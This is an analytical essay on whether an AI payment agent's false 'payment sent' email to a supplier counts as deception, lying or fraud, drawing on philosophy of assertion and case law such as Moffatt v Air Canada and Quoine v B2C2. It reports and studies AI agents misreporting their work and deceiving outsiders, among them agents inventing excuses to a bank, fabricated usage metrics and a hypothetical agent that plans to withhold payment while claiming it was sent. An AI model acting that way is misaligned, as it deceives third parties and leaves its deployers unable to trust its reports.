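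A gain is better evidence of deception if the agent wrote the message to obtain it. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a simulation by the testing company Vals AI, in which six agents tried to recover a train fare after the deadline for claims had passed. The passenger's bank wanted to verify her identity, but she had told the agents that she wouldn't do anything herself. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made up excuses for her absence, saying first that she was overseas and later that she was somewhere remote with poor phone reception. These excuses could only help if an outsider believed them, since the passenger knew where she was. The evidence is limited, because Vals AI ran each model once and Gemini recognized during the run that it was in a test. The excuses also didn't work, and none of the six agents recovered any money, although together they sent the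 bank 152 messages.

Researchers could look for the same motive in a payment agent by repeating one failed transfer while varying whether the agent reports to the buyer or the supplier and whether a delay would help the buyer. If false reports increased mainly when the agent wrote to the supplier and a delay helped the buyer, the buyer's gain would probably be part of the explanation.

### What the agent believes and intends

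Writing to the supplier gives the agent no new information about the payment. If the agent never called the payment tool and had no view about whether the money had moved, it still has none when it emails the supplier. The belief conditions in D1 and D2 therefore have the same result for the email as for a report to the buyer.

The intention conditions may apply differently when the message reaches a third party. A closing report to the buyer can be little more than a habit, but there is hardly any reason to tell a creditor "payment sent" except to make the creditor believe it. This makes the agent more like Michael in the bridge example. It still doesn't prove intent, because the agent may only have been following a checklist that ended with "notify the supplier".

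Recorded reasoning can help determine whether a false report was deceptive. Across 16 models in the AI Village, Tekofsky found no case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers for the puzzle game, its reasoning described them as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which shows that the numbers were meant to impress the reader. If they misled a journalist, this could be enough for D2, but D1 would need evidence that the agent believed the numbers were false.

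In the withheld payment, an investigator no longer has to infer whom the agent meant to mislead, because its reasoning names the supplier.

How the report reached the supplier also matters. Suppose the agent sent it only to the buyer, and a bookkeeper forwarded it. The agent hasn't lied to the supplier, because it never addressed the supplier. If the agent expected only the buyer to read the report, it hasn't deceived the supplier under D1 or D2 either, although it has under the causal definition.

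### When the agent relies on its own false report

Many agents keep a memory, a set of notes that later sessions can read. This makes a sixth case possible, the *repeated report*. On Monday, the payment tool returns an error. The agent registers the error but tells the buyer "payment sent" so that the buyer will close the task. The software saves "invoice paid Monday" to the agent's memory and leaves out the error. On Thursday, the supplier asks about its invoice. A new session reads the note and emails the supplier that the payment was sent.

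If the buyer believed Monday's report, the agent deceived it under both D1 and D2. Thursday's email meets neither definition. By Sahbane and colleagues' behavioral test, the agent now believes that it paid, since it would have told the supplier about a failure if its memory had recorded one. It is like an agent that trusted a bank's false confirmation, except that it produced the confirmation itself. The supplier bears the losses even though the email it received was sincere and the insincere report stayed inside the company.

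Under intention-based definitions, the supplier was misled but not deceived, because nobody intended it to have a false belief. A defender of these definitions could still argue that the deception began on Monday if the agent had saved the report in order to mislead later readers. In the same way, a manager who puts a false entry in a ledger, knowing that a clerk will read it out to creditors, deceives the creditors through an honest clerk. But the agent's only goal on Monday was to get the buyer to close a task.

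On the causal definition, the whole chain deceives the supplier. On Park and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on what counts as one system. The same agent produced both the false note and the email, so it makes sense to treat the agent and its memory as a single system, unlike a case where a bank's false confirmation misleads the agent from outside. Otherwise an agent could avoid being called deceptive by writing itself a false note. A single chain still doesn't show a pattern, but there would be one if the agent regularly saved claims of success without the errors that contradicted them, and the resulting emails promoted some outcome.

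In a similar case in the AI Village, agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 saved this claim to its memory. Over dozens of emails, the claim grew until Opus was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

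Opus's memory contained both its colleague's claim and the refusal Heifer had sent it. If Opus had seen only the claim, repeating it would have been an honest error. Tekofsky thinks the most obvious explanation is that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. That could explain why Opus repeated "validated", but not the claim of global deployment, which neither note supported. An investigator should therefore compare an email with the memory behind it, because an agent can rely on a false note for part of a claim and make up the rest.

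A false note can begin as a placeholder or an instruction rather than a false report. OpenAI's o3 model, asked to create a Twitter account, got stuck and made up a username and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspects that when o3's memory was later condensed, o3 lost the information that such details were invented. Condensing could likewise shorten a payment agent's note from "mark as paid once confirmed" to "paid".

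### What the sender guarantees

The supplier may feel that the buyer broke its word as well as giving it a false belief. Thomas Carson, who proposed D2, has a definition of lying that captures this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, a person lies by making a false statement to someone if:

- the speaker believes that the statement is false or probably false, or at least doesn't believe that it is true;
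- the speaker makes it in a context where doing so *warrants* its truth, which means promising or guaranteeing, openly or by implication, that it is true;
- the speaker doesn't think that this guarantee is absent.

Carson doesn't think lying requires an intention to deceive. In one of his examples, a dean knows that a student cheated on an exam but punishes only students who confess, so the student denies it. The student doesn't expect the dean to believe him, but Carson still counts the denial as a lie.

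Whether a statement carries a guarantee depends on the situation. When two hardened negotiators each say "that is the highest I can go", neither expects the other to take it as a guarantee. A payment notice does carry one, because suppliers act on such notices and the buyer is in a much better position to know whether it has paid. An internal report may carry less of a guarantee if the buyer treats its agent's reports as drafts to check. The email to the supplier can therefore add a guarantee that the internal report lacked.

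This affects whether the email is a lie but not whether it is deception, since neither D1 nor D2 mentions a guarantee. It also raises the question of who gives the guarantee. An agent with no beliefs would automatically meet Carson's first and third conditions, so whether it lied would depend entirely on the guarantee. But a guarantee is a kind of promise, and the supplier can't hold the agent to a promise. Carson's alternative version, in which the speaker must *intend* to warrant the statement, again requires the agent to have intentions. It is more natural to think that the buyer gives the guarantee, since the email goes out in its name. The buyer could weaken it by adding "written by an AI system, please check with your bank", but suppliers would then have less reason to rely on the email when deciding whether to ship goods.

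### Pretense and the question of who is speaking

If a language model's output isn't really speech, the agent can't guarantee anything. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) argues that such output is literally meaningless and that chatbot users are usually playing a game of make-believe. One of his examples is ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought people who became emotionally involved with it were deluded, including his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she used it. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatergoer who cries when a character dies.

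The supplier hasn't joined any such game. It received what looks like an ordinary customer email, with no sign that a program wrote it. Mallory accepts that some people mistakenly believe they are dealing with a person, rather than pretending that they are. He argues that this mistake isn't the norm among chatbot users, but it could easily be the norm among people who receive unlabeled emails from agents.

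A disclaimer that an agent wrote "payment sent" wouldn't solve the problem. On Mallory's account, people can use make-believe to learn about the real world, as when they treat a calculator as answering their questions and learn a sum. A supplier that had read the disclaimer could use the message in the same way, and would end up with a real but false belief about its money. Mallory's view could show that the agent didn't lie, but it doesn't show that the supplier wasn't deceived, because people can deceive without making a statement.

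Other philosophers accept that a model's output may have meaning but deny that the model asserts anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if its output has the function of describing the world and others can sanction the entity. They think some models may meet the first requirement but not the second. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that a sanction in this sense must be bad for the speaker. People can stop trusting a chatbot, and developers can train it on users' complaints, but current chatbots have no interests that either response could harm.

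The buyer does have interests, since the supplier can stop giving the buyer credit if the money never arrives. The best reply for those who deny that agents make assertions is therefore that the deployer, not the agent, makes the assertion, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father requests flour through his eight-year-old daughter by sending her to buy it. They also discuss a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses everything the system writes, so the statements are the department's.

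This reply also answers the question, quoted in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025), of why an airport announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. If the airport is making the assertion, it doesn't matter whether the employee or the computer produced the words.

Williams and Bayne raise two objections to the proxy view. The first is that ordinary conversations with a chatbot have no obvious person or company behind the words. This doesn't apply to the email to the supplier, which goes out in the buyer's name. The second objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is more serious. A proxy that reads from a script only passes on someone else's assertion, but one that chooses what to say makes its own assertions about what that person thinks, so it would need the mental abilities whose existence is in dispute. The instructed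 statement resembles reading from a script, but in the withheld payment case the agent decides to write something that the buyer doesn't know is false and may never have wanted it to say. The buyer can still count as asserting it if the buyer has endorsed in advance whatever the agent sends, as a company does when it lets form letters go out with a printed signature.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr objects that a proxy can't account for what speakers owe their listeners. Someone who makes a false statement owes an explanation or apology to the person who heard it. But if a home assistant that is still learning wrongly tells its owner that the sun is shining, the owner can't reasonably expect Amazon to apologize. Löhr accepts, however, that Amazon owes an apology when a customer orders chocolate through the assistant and gets socks. A payment notice is more like the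 chocolate order than the remark about the weather, and the supplier never agreed to put up with mistakes while someone else's agent learned. Löhr's objection is therefore weak in the supplier's case, even if it works for the owner of a talking assistant.

Some philosophers look for a middle position. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to toddlers, who can answer "zoo!" when asked what they did today but lack some of what full assertion requires. They call this "proto-assertion". Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that machines meet different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Both views may describe the agent well, but the supplier took the email as a full assertion by the buyer. If the buyer did make that assertion, the agent's limitations don't weaken it.

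A drawback of the proxy view is that whether the email is a lie depends on what the buyer believed, since the buyer is the one asserting. A buyer that trusted its agent made an honest mistake, even if the agent's reasoning contained a plan to mislead the supplier. The law also has to look beyond the agent because, as New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) points out, AI systems are not legal persons.

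### Whether the concept changes or only the harm

One could argue that the supplier's arrival changes only how much damage the deception does. The definitions refer to "others" or "another person", and a supplier fits these words as well as a buyer does. On this view, the lost goods, the interest and the loan fee make the deception more serious, just as a larger sum makes a theft more serious.

No definition gives a different answer just because the reader is outside the company. A bookkeeper who believed the instructed statement would have been deceived in the same way as the supplier. But besides the harm, the email differs in that its reader knows less, the buyer gains from it, and its aim is sometimes clearer. These differences can change a verdict before anyone loses money, and the supplier could have been deceived even if it had never shipped the order.

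The table compares the agent's report to the buyer with its email to the supplier, assuming that agents can have beliefs and intentions and that every reader except the manager believed the message. A single verdict applies to both messages. Where an arrow joins two verdicts, the first is for the report and the second is for the email.

| Case | Causal definition | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | D1 | D2 | Reason for any change |
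|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | Yes | Depends on a pattern | Depends → more likely | Depends → more likely | Depends → more likely | The buyer gains if the supplier ships, and the agent has little reason to email a creditor except to convince it. |
| No call | Yes | Unlikely if it happens once | Unlikely if it happens once | No, if confabulated | Depends → more likely | The agent still has no view about the payment, but it is more likely to be trying to convince the reader. |
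| Withheld payment | Yes | Likely | Depends → likely | Likely → yes | Likely → yes | If the recorded reasoning is reliable, it shows a plan to mislead the supplier, whose belief helps the agent keep the money. |
| Wrong confirmation | Yes | Unlikely | No → depends | No | No | The buyer now gains. A recurring error would qualify if the supplier's belief is compared with the facts. |
| Instructed statement | No → yes | No → depends | No → likely | No → yes, by the manager | No → yes, by the manager | The manager knew the truth and the supplier didn't. Park and colleagues' definition depends on whether the agent regularly follows such instructions. Chen and colleagues' applies if the buyer is the signaler. |
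| Repeated report | Yes | Depends on a pattern | Depends → unlikely | Yes → no | Yes → no | By Thursday, the agent believes its own saved report. |

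## Whose knowledge and intent count when a company speaks through an agent

Lawyers who have considered the question mostly agree with the philosophers who treat an agent's email as its deployer's assertion. A supplier that alleges fraud over an email from a buyer's agent therefore has to show what the buyer knew or believed. This is hard because a company knows things only through the people who work for it, and perhaps none of them saw the email. The leading cases come from Canada, England and Singapore, whose law has common roots, though their courts don't bind one another.

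### Responsibility for the words

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. As Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, a chatbot on the site said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on November 17. Air Canada refused because it didn't allow applications after the flight. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

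Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and asked for $880, Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* reports. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this argument "remarkable" and said it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for the information there.

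In the passage that Low quotes in an email to other lawyers (2024), the separate-entity theory is Rivers's reading of an argument that Air Canada hadn't explained, although commentators often describe the theory as the airline's own. Rivers therefore rejected it without hearing anyone defend it properly.

Rivers found that the airline had made a negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners lists five elements of that claim: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance and a resulting loss. None of them required Rivers to decide what the chatbot or anyone at Air Canada knew. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* gives the damages as $650.88, essentially the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Steve Hedley, in a 2024 message about the case, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis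 of the problem. The case is a useful example of a company being held liable for a program's statements, but it doesn't show how a court would handle an allegation of fraud.

Guidance on English law points the same way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published a statement on AI harms that aren't deliberate. The statement isn't binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarizes the taskforce's view that deceit or negligent misstatement may arise where a person has adopted, authorized or held out an AI system's output. Another law firm, Freshfields, adds that liability is more likely if a company presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. The buyer did much the same when it let its agent email creditors in its name.

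California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some developers had already attempted this argument, but the legislature's own analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), says the defense "has not been legally tested" and calls the bill "largely preemptive".

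TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the bill would create strict liability, or liability without fault. The final text addresses much of this objection. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and other people's fault, and plaintiffs must still prove their claims. The bill would stop the buyer from defending itself against the supplier by saying that the agent acted on its own. The buyer could probably still argue that nobody at the company knew the email was false, because a supplier suing for fraud must prove knowledge.

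### What the supplier would have to prove

The classic test for fraud comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889), a case about a false statement in a company's prospectus. A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it:

1. knowing that it is false,
2. without believing that it is true, or
3. recklessly, not caring whether it is true or false.

In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell treated recklessness as one way of lacking belief, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true can't really believe it. Carelessly making a false statement without reasonable grounds may be evidence of fraud, but it isn't fraud if the speaker honestly believed the statement.

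Knowledge of falsity and absence of belief closely match the belief conditions in D1 and D2. If a court applied the test to the AI agent itself, an agent without beliefs would commit fraud every time it sent a false email, even if it was repeating the bank's mistake. The test makes sense only for someone who could have believed the statement, which in practice means a person at the buying company.

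In the instructed statement, that person is the manager, who knew that nobody had paid. The manager's dishonesty also counts against the buyer. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the House of Lords held a principal liable for fraud that an agent commits within the scope of employment, whether or not the principal benefits. ("Agent" in this older legal sense means a person who acts for someone else, the principal.) The buyer would therefore be liable even if the manager had only wanted to hide a personal mistake. The supplier's main difficulty would be proving what the manager knew.

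The wrong confirmation is nearly as easy to judge, since nobody at the buyer had reason to doubt the bank. Perhaps the buyer should have checked its balance before telling a creditor it had paid, but failing to do so would be carelessness at most.

The definitions of deception treat the failed call, the no call case and the withheld payment very differently, but in all three, nobody at the buyer had a dishonest state of mind as long as no employee knew about the missing payment and the email. This result is hardest to accept for the withheld payment. If a human bookkeeper had written down a plan to keep the money and tell the supplier it had been sent, the supplier could hardly have better evidence of fraud, and under *Lloyd* the buyer would be liable for the bookkeeper's fraud. When an AI agent writes the same plan, there is no employee whose fraud the buyer could be liable for.

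Rivers's reasoning makes this worse for the supplier. If an agent is part of the company's equipment, as the chatbot was part of the website, the company can't disown its words, but the agent also has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to the company. The agent's recorded reasoning would still help the supplier if an employee had read it and let the email go out.

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, includes this "mental element" among the legal issues that AI raises. It warns of cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for what an AI system does (quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). The withheld payment comes close to being such a case for fraud, although the supplier may have other claims that don't depend on anyone's knowledge.

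The paper makes no proposals for reform. It raises the "perhaps radical" option, though, of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*. That might let a court find a guilty mind in the agent, but a buyer could then revive the argument that Rivers thought remarkable by saying that the agent was a separate person and had lied on its own behalf. Legal personality would help the supplier only if the buyer remained liable for the agent's fraud, as it would for an employee's, or if the agent had money of its own.

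### When one employee knows and the agent speaks

Suppose that an engineer at the buyer saw on a screen that the transfer had failed and assumed that a colleague was dealing with it. She doesn't know that the agent has emailed the supplier a false statement about the transfer. The company's statement isn't necessarily fraudulent just because one of its employees knows the truth.

In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), the Court of Appeal rejected that method. A couple bought a bungalow from Strain for £2,400. Skinner, an estate agent acting for him, had told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks appeared soon after they moved in, and the bungalow turned out to have already subsided four times. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement false, but he hadn't authorized the statement and didn't know Skinner was making it. Skinner didn't know those facts.

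The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, cleared both men of fraud, though in Strain's case "with reservations". The couple argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's words together amounted to fraud. Devlin answered that one person's knowledge can be added to another's, but that there was "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty". The Court of Appeal agreed.

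Devlin had written about the problem years earlier, as a barrister, and distinguished two cases in which the principal knows the truth and the agent unknowingly says something false. If the principal deliberately keeps the agent ignorant, hoping that the agent will say something false, the principal is liable. If the agent is ignorant by accident, nobody has been dishonest. The engineer who assumes that a colleague is handling the failed transfer falls into the second case. She would fall into the first if she knew that the agent was about to email the supplier and kept the failure out of its records so that it would report success.

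In *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin also separated two senses of knowing a fact. A person may know it only in the sense of having been told it once and "pigeon-holed" it in the brain. Deceit requires that the person be fully conscious of the fact. An error message in a session log resembles the pigeonholed fact, and is even further from conscious knowledge if no human has opened the log. So although the buyer's computers hold a perfect record of the failed payment, that record alone doesn't make the buyer fraudulent.

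The supplier's best reply is that Strain was an individual, while the buyer is a company, which always speaks through somebody. Lord Justice Singleton briefly considered companies in the same case. He said that if an officer writes something untrue when many other officers know the facts, a court may well find that the writer didn't believe it or was reckless about whether it was true. This helps the supplier when a person wrote the letter, because it is natural to suspect that he had heard what his colleagues knew. The reasoning doesn't apply well to an AI agent, which has only the information in its context.

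American law starts from a wider rule, under which a company generally counts as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. Courts disagree about how far this rule helps to prove fraud. Some look for a particular official who was responsible for the statement and knew it was false. In *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), a securities case, a federal appeals court said that a company's fraudulent intent could sometimes be inferred without identifying such an official. The court reasoned that if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none, someone who knew the sales figures would surely have approved the announcement. That inference depends on human approval, but companies often use an agent to pay invoices so that nobody has to approve each email.

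In *Armstrong*, the judges accepted that a principal is liable when one agent fraudulently supplies false information and an innocent agent passes it on. If a bookkeeper had saved "invoice paid" to the AI agent's memory to fool creditors, the buyer would therefore be liable for fraud when the AI agent sincerely repeated it in Thursday's email. But if the AI agent wrote the false note itself on Monday, the buyer would escape liability, because no dishonest person supplied the information.

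### Looking to the programmer

When no person made a particular statement, a court can examine the state of mind of the person who built the system that made it. The Singapore Court of Appeal took this approach to contracts between two computer programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 traded using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. When an exchange had too few orders for the software to calculate a price, it offered Ethereum by default at 10 Bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's exchange reduced the number of orders and triggered automatic purchases for two other traders. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ethereum.

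Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders had bought by mistake, that B2C2 knew or should have known this, and that the contracts were invalid. But nobody at B2C2 had been watching the trades. The majority decided that the relevant state of mind was that of the programmer, Boonen. It asked whether he had set the price knowing, or when he ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost on this point.

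*Quoine* concerns mistakes in contracts rather than deceit, but its method would suit some payment systems. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that emails "payment sent" as soon as the software requests a transfer, before the bank replies. A court could ask why she wrote it that way. If she assumed that transfers never fail, she was careless. If she wanted creditors to wait longer for their money, there is a much stronger case that she didn't care whether the emails were true.

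The majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and can't develop responses of their own. A language model's output is usually partly random. More importantly, nobody wrote a rule that tells the agent to report success after an error. The developer that trained the model had never heard of the supplier, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions may not have thought about failed transfers. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that question for systems that run without human involvement.

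Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, thought it artificial to ask what Boonen had foreseen long before the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was going on would have thought. Mance found the answer obvious, because Boonen's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have allowed the trades to be undone.

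Mance's test is easier to apply to an AI agent, because it doesn't require anyone to trace the agent's words back to a programmer's plan. Any employee who had seen the payment tool's error would have known that the email was false. But Mance was deciding whether B2C2 could keep a windfall, which he didn't think depended on whether B2C2 had misbehaved in bringing the trades about. What an employee would have known is a reasonable basis for undoing a bargain, but it can't show that a real person was dishonest, as *Derry v Peek* requires.

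### When the deployer knows about the errors

The hardest case is a buyer that knows its agent sometimes reports failed payments as sent and keeps using it. The barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court noted in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that few AI cases have reached the courts. Any answer therefore has to come from older ideas about recklessness.

The invented agent from earlier wrote 942 "sent" reports, of which 45 were false. Suppose it emails them all to suppliers and the buyer's finance director knows these figures. Any given email is about 95% likely to be true, so she can honestly believe each one, and the test in *Derry v Peek* depends on belief in the statement that misled the supplier. She may be foolish to tolerate the errors, but foolishness isn't enough to establish fraud. In *Horrocks v. Lowe*, a defamation case quoted in Alexi's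 *The law of qualified privilege*, Lord Diplock warned against equating indifference to the truth with carelessness or irrationality in forming a belief.

However, the director knows that some suppliers will be misled, even though she can't say which. Suppose a shopkeeper has 1,000 sealed boxes, knows that 45 are empty, and tells every customer that their box is full. He is also right more than 95% of the time, but most people would still say that he cheated the 45 customers who got empty boxes. A newspaper editor knows that some of next year's stories will contain errors, yet nobody calls the paper a fraud. The editor tries to catch the errors, and readers know that newspapers make them. The shopkeeper didn't open the boxes or mention the risk, though he could have done either.

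A percentage alone doesn't show which of them the director resembles. What she did after learning it is much better evidence. If she told her engineers to compare every email with the bank's records before it went out, the errors sent before that check was in place look like the editor's. If she rejected an inexpensive check because suppliers who think they have been paid keep shipping goods, a court could reasonably infer that she didn't care whether the emails were true. This would be a new application of *Derry v Peek*, and a court might treat even the second decision as merely negligent.

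The overall error rate can also hide situations in which the director can't honestly believe the agent's report. In the invented example, 44 of the 45 false reports came after the payment tool returned "ok" without a confirmation number. Suppose that only 10 successful payments produced the same reply, and the agent reported all of them as sent. Then 44 of the 54 "sent" emails that followed this reply, or about 81%, were false. A director who knows this can't honestly believe the next such email, even though the agent is right 95% of the time overall.

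The case is simpler still if a manager learns at noon that the payment tool is down and leaves the agent emailing suppliers all afternoon. The majority in *Quoine* anticipated a similar situation. It would have taken into account anything the programmer, or the person running the software, learned before the contract was made, so that someone who discovered a mistake and let the program run to exploit it couldn't use the program's innocent design as a defence.

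This could reward ignorance, because a buyer that never measures its agent's errors has no known error rate to be reckless about. The doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses the problem. The Singapore judges treated shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, so a director who switches off the bank check to avoid seeing the results should get no benefit from not having seen them. A director who never thought to check is harder to hold liable, at least for fraud. But if a supplier writes to her personally to say that the money never arrived, the buyer will find it much harder to claim later that nobody knew.

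## What the recipient can claim with and without proof of intent

If the buyer can pay its debts, proving fraud may get the supplier only $10,000 more. The supplier is short $75,900: the $40,000 invoice, the $25,000 price of the new order, $900 in overdraft interest and the $10,000 loan fee. It can recover most of this under contract law, whatever anyone at the buyer knew. The loan fee is the hardest item to recover this way because the buyer may have had no reason to foresee it. Proof of fraud matters more if the buyer is insolvent, or if the supplier wants to sue a manager personally.

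### Claims that ignore the buyer's state of mind

In both English and US law, telling a creditor that you have paid a debt doesn't pay it, so the buyer still owes the $40,000 in all five cases. It also owes $25,000 for the new order once that payment is due. An honest mistake is no defense to either claim, so a buyer misled by its bank must pay just like a buyer whose manager lied.

Late payment is also a breach of contract. English contract damages are meant to put the supplier where it would have been if the buyer had kept its promise, but they cover only losses that both sides could reasonably have had in mind. In *Doyle v Olby* (1969), Lord Denning contrasted this limit with the rule for fraud, and the House of Lords quoted him with approval in *Smith New Court Securities Ltd v Citibank NA* (1997). Overdraft interest is an ordinary result of late payment, so the supplier can probably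 recover the $900 if the invoice was already due. It probably can't recover the $10,000 unless it told the buyer about the loan when they made the contract. If the invoice wasn't yet due, the buyer hadn't broken its promise to pay, and the supplier needs a claim based on the email.

The email can become part of a contract. Suppose the supplier writes that it will accept the new order once the buyer has paid the last invoice, and the agent replies "payment sent". An English court might treat this reply as a term of the new contract, because the supplier relied on it and the buyer was in a better position to know whether it had paid. If the reply was false, the buyer would then be in breach, even if the bank had misled everyone at the buyer. In effect, the court would be enforcing the kind of guarantee that Carson describes.

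Courts in both countries can also apply estoppel, which stops people from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. Estoppel doesn't require dishonesty, but it adds little to the supplier's claim, because holding the buyer to "payment sent" would mean treating the $40,000 as paid. It is more useful against a defense. For example, the contract might let the supplier charge a late fee only if it complains within seven days of a missed payment. If the supplier missed that deadline because it believed the email, the buyer shouldn't be able to rely on it.

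The buyer's legal position can get worse after the agent sends the email. In English law, someone who discovers that their earlier statement was false must correct it before the other side acts on it, and staying silent can be fraud. Suppose the bank wrongly confirms the payment on Monday, a bookkeeper learns the truth on Tuesday, and the supplier ships on Wednesday. If the bookkeeper knows about the email and says nothing, the buyer may be liable for fraud even though Monday's email was an honest mistake. A correction on Tuesday would have saved the $25,000 order, though it might have come too late to prevent the overdraft.

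English law has no general rule that makes companies pay for whatever harm their AI systems cause. According to SCL, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that liability without fault arises only under product liability rules, and that these typically apply only to AI inside a physical product. A payment agent is software with no physical product around it, so these rules are unlikely to help the supplier.

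### Undoing the new order

Under the law of England and Wales, a party that enters a contract because of a misrepresentation can usually rescind it, which means undoing the contract and returning both sides to their earlier positions. An innocent misrepresentation is enough, so rescission is possible even after a wrong confirmation from the bank. The *Misrepresentation Act 1967* allows rescission even if both sides have already performed the contract.

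Whether the supplier can rescind depends partly on when it agreed to the new order. If it agreed after reading the email, the email may have induced that contract. If it had already agreed and was only delaying the shipment, the email induced no contract that the supplier could rescind, because it affected only delivery.

Suppose the goods cost the supplier $18,000 to make and are still in the buyer's warehouse. If the supplier rescinds, it gets the goods back but gives up its claim to the $25,000 price and gets nothing for the $900 or the $10,000. This leaves the supplier worse off if the buyer can pay. But if the buyer is insolvent and its creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar, the price claim is worth only $2,500, and recovering the goods is much better.

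Rescission doesn't let the supplier take back goods that the buyer has used up or sold to an innocent customer. The supplier would also normally have to tell the buyer that it was rescinding. Legal Guide's *Misrep Remedies* describes an exception for a defrauded car seller, who could rescind by a clear act without informing the buyer. That exception matters mainly when the fraudster has disappeared.

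If the misrepresentation wasn't fraudulent, the court can also uphold the contract and award damages instead of rescission, where it considers this fair. Estates Gazette's *Damages in lieu of rescission* explains that this is the only way to get damages under the Act when the speaker wasn't negligent. The court seems to lose this power if something else prevents rescission. So if the bank's mistake caused the email and the buyer has resold the goods, the supplier has only its claim for the price.

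### Careless statements

English courts also award damages for careless statements, but only if the speaker had a duty to take care, which under *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) requires a special relationship with the recipient. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon*, Lord Denning applied this duty to someone who claims special knowledge and makes a statement to persuade another person to enter a contract. The buyer has special knowledge of its own payments. A duty is easier to establish if the agent's email answered a question about the new order than if it was a routine notice.

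The supplier must then show that the buyer was careless. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's view that a deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm its AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Researchers have documented so many false completion reports that a buyer would now struggle to call one unforeseeable. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* lists other facts that could matter, including whether the reader could tell the message came from an AI system and whether that system was well known to hallucinate. The email to the supplier gave no sign that an AI system had written it.

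A buyer that let its agent send payment notices without checking them against the bank's records was probably careless in the failed call, the no call case and the withheld payment. The agent's hidden plan in the withheld payment doesn't strengthen a claim of carelessness, because the same check would have caught all three messages. In the wrong confirmation, the bank's own system reported success, so an automatic check might have approved the email.

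Negligence covers fewer losses than fraud because the loss must be of a foreseeable kind and fall within the scope of the speaker's duty. The Commercial Court's *Scope of Duty in 2024* (2024) illustrates the duty requirement with a doctor who gave negligent advice about haemophilia. The patient later had a child with haemophilia and autism. The UK Supreme Court allowed her to recover the extra costs of the haemophilia but not those of the autism. The autism was an unrelated risk of any pregnancy and outside the scope of the doctor's engagement.

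For the supplier, the $900 probably falls within the scope of the buyer's duty, since businesses spend money they believe is on its way. The loan fee probably doesn't, unless the supplier had mentioned the loan before the agent's message. The result for the new order depends on why the buyer fails to pay for it. Suppose a fire destroys the buyer's warehouse after delivery and leaves the buyer insolvent. The supplier would have lost the same goods even if the $40,000 had really gone out, so this loss is probably outside the scope of the duty.

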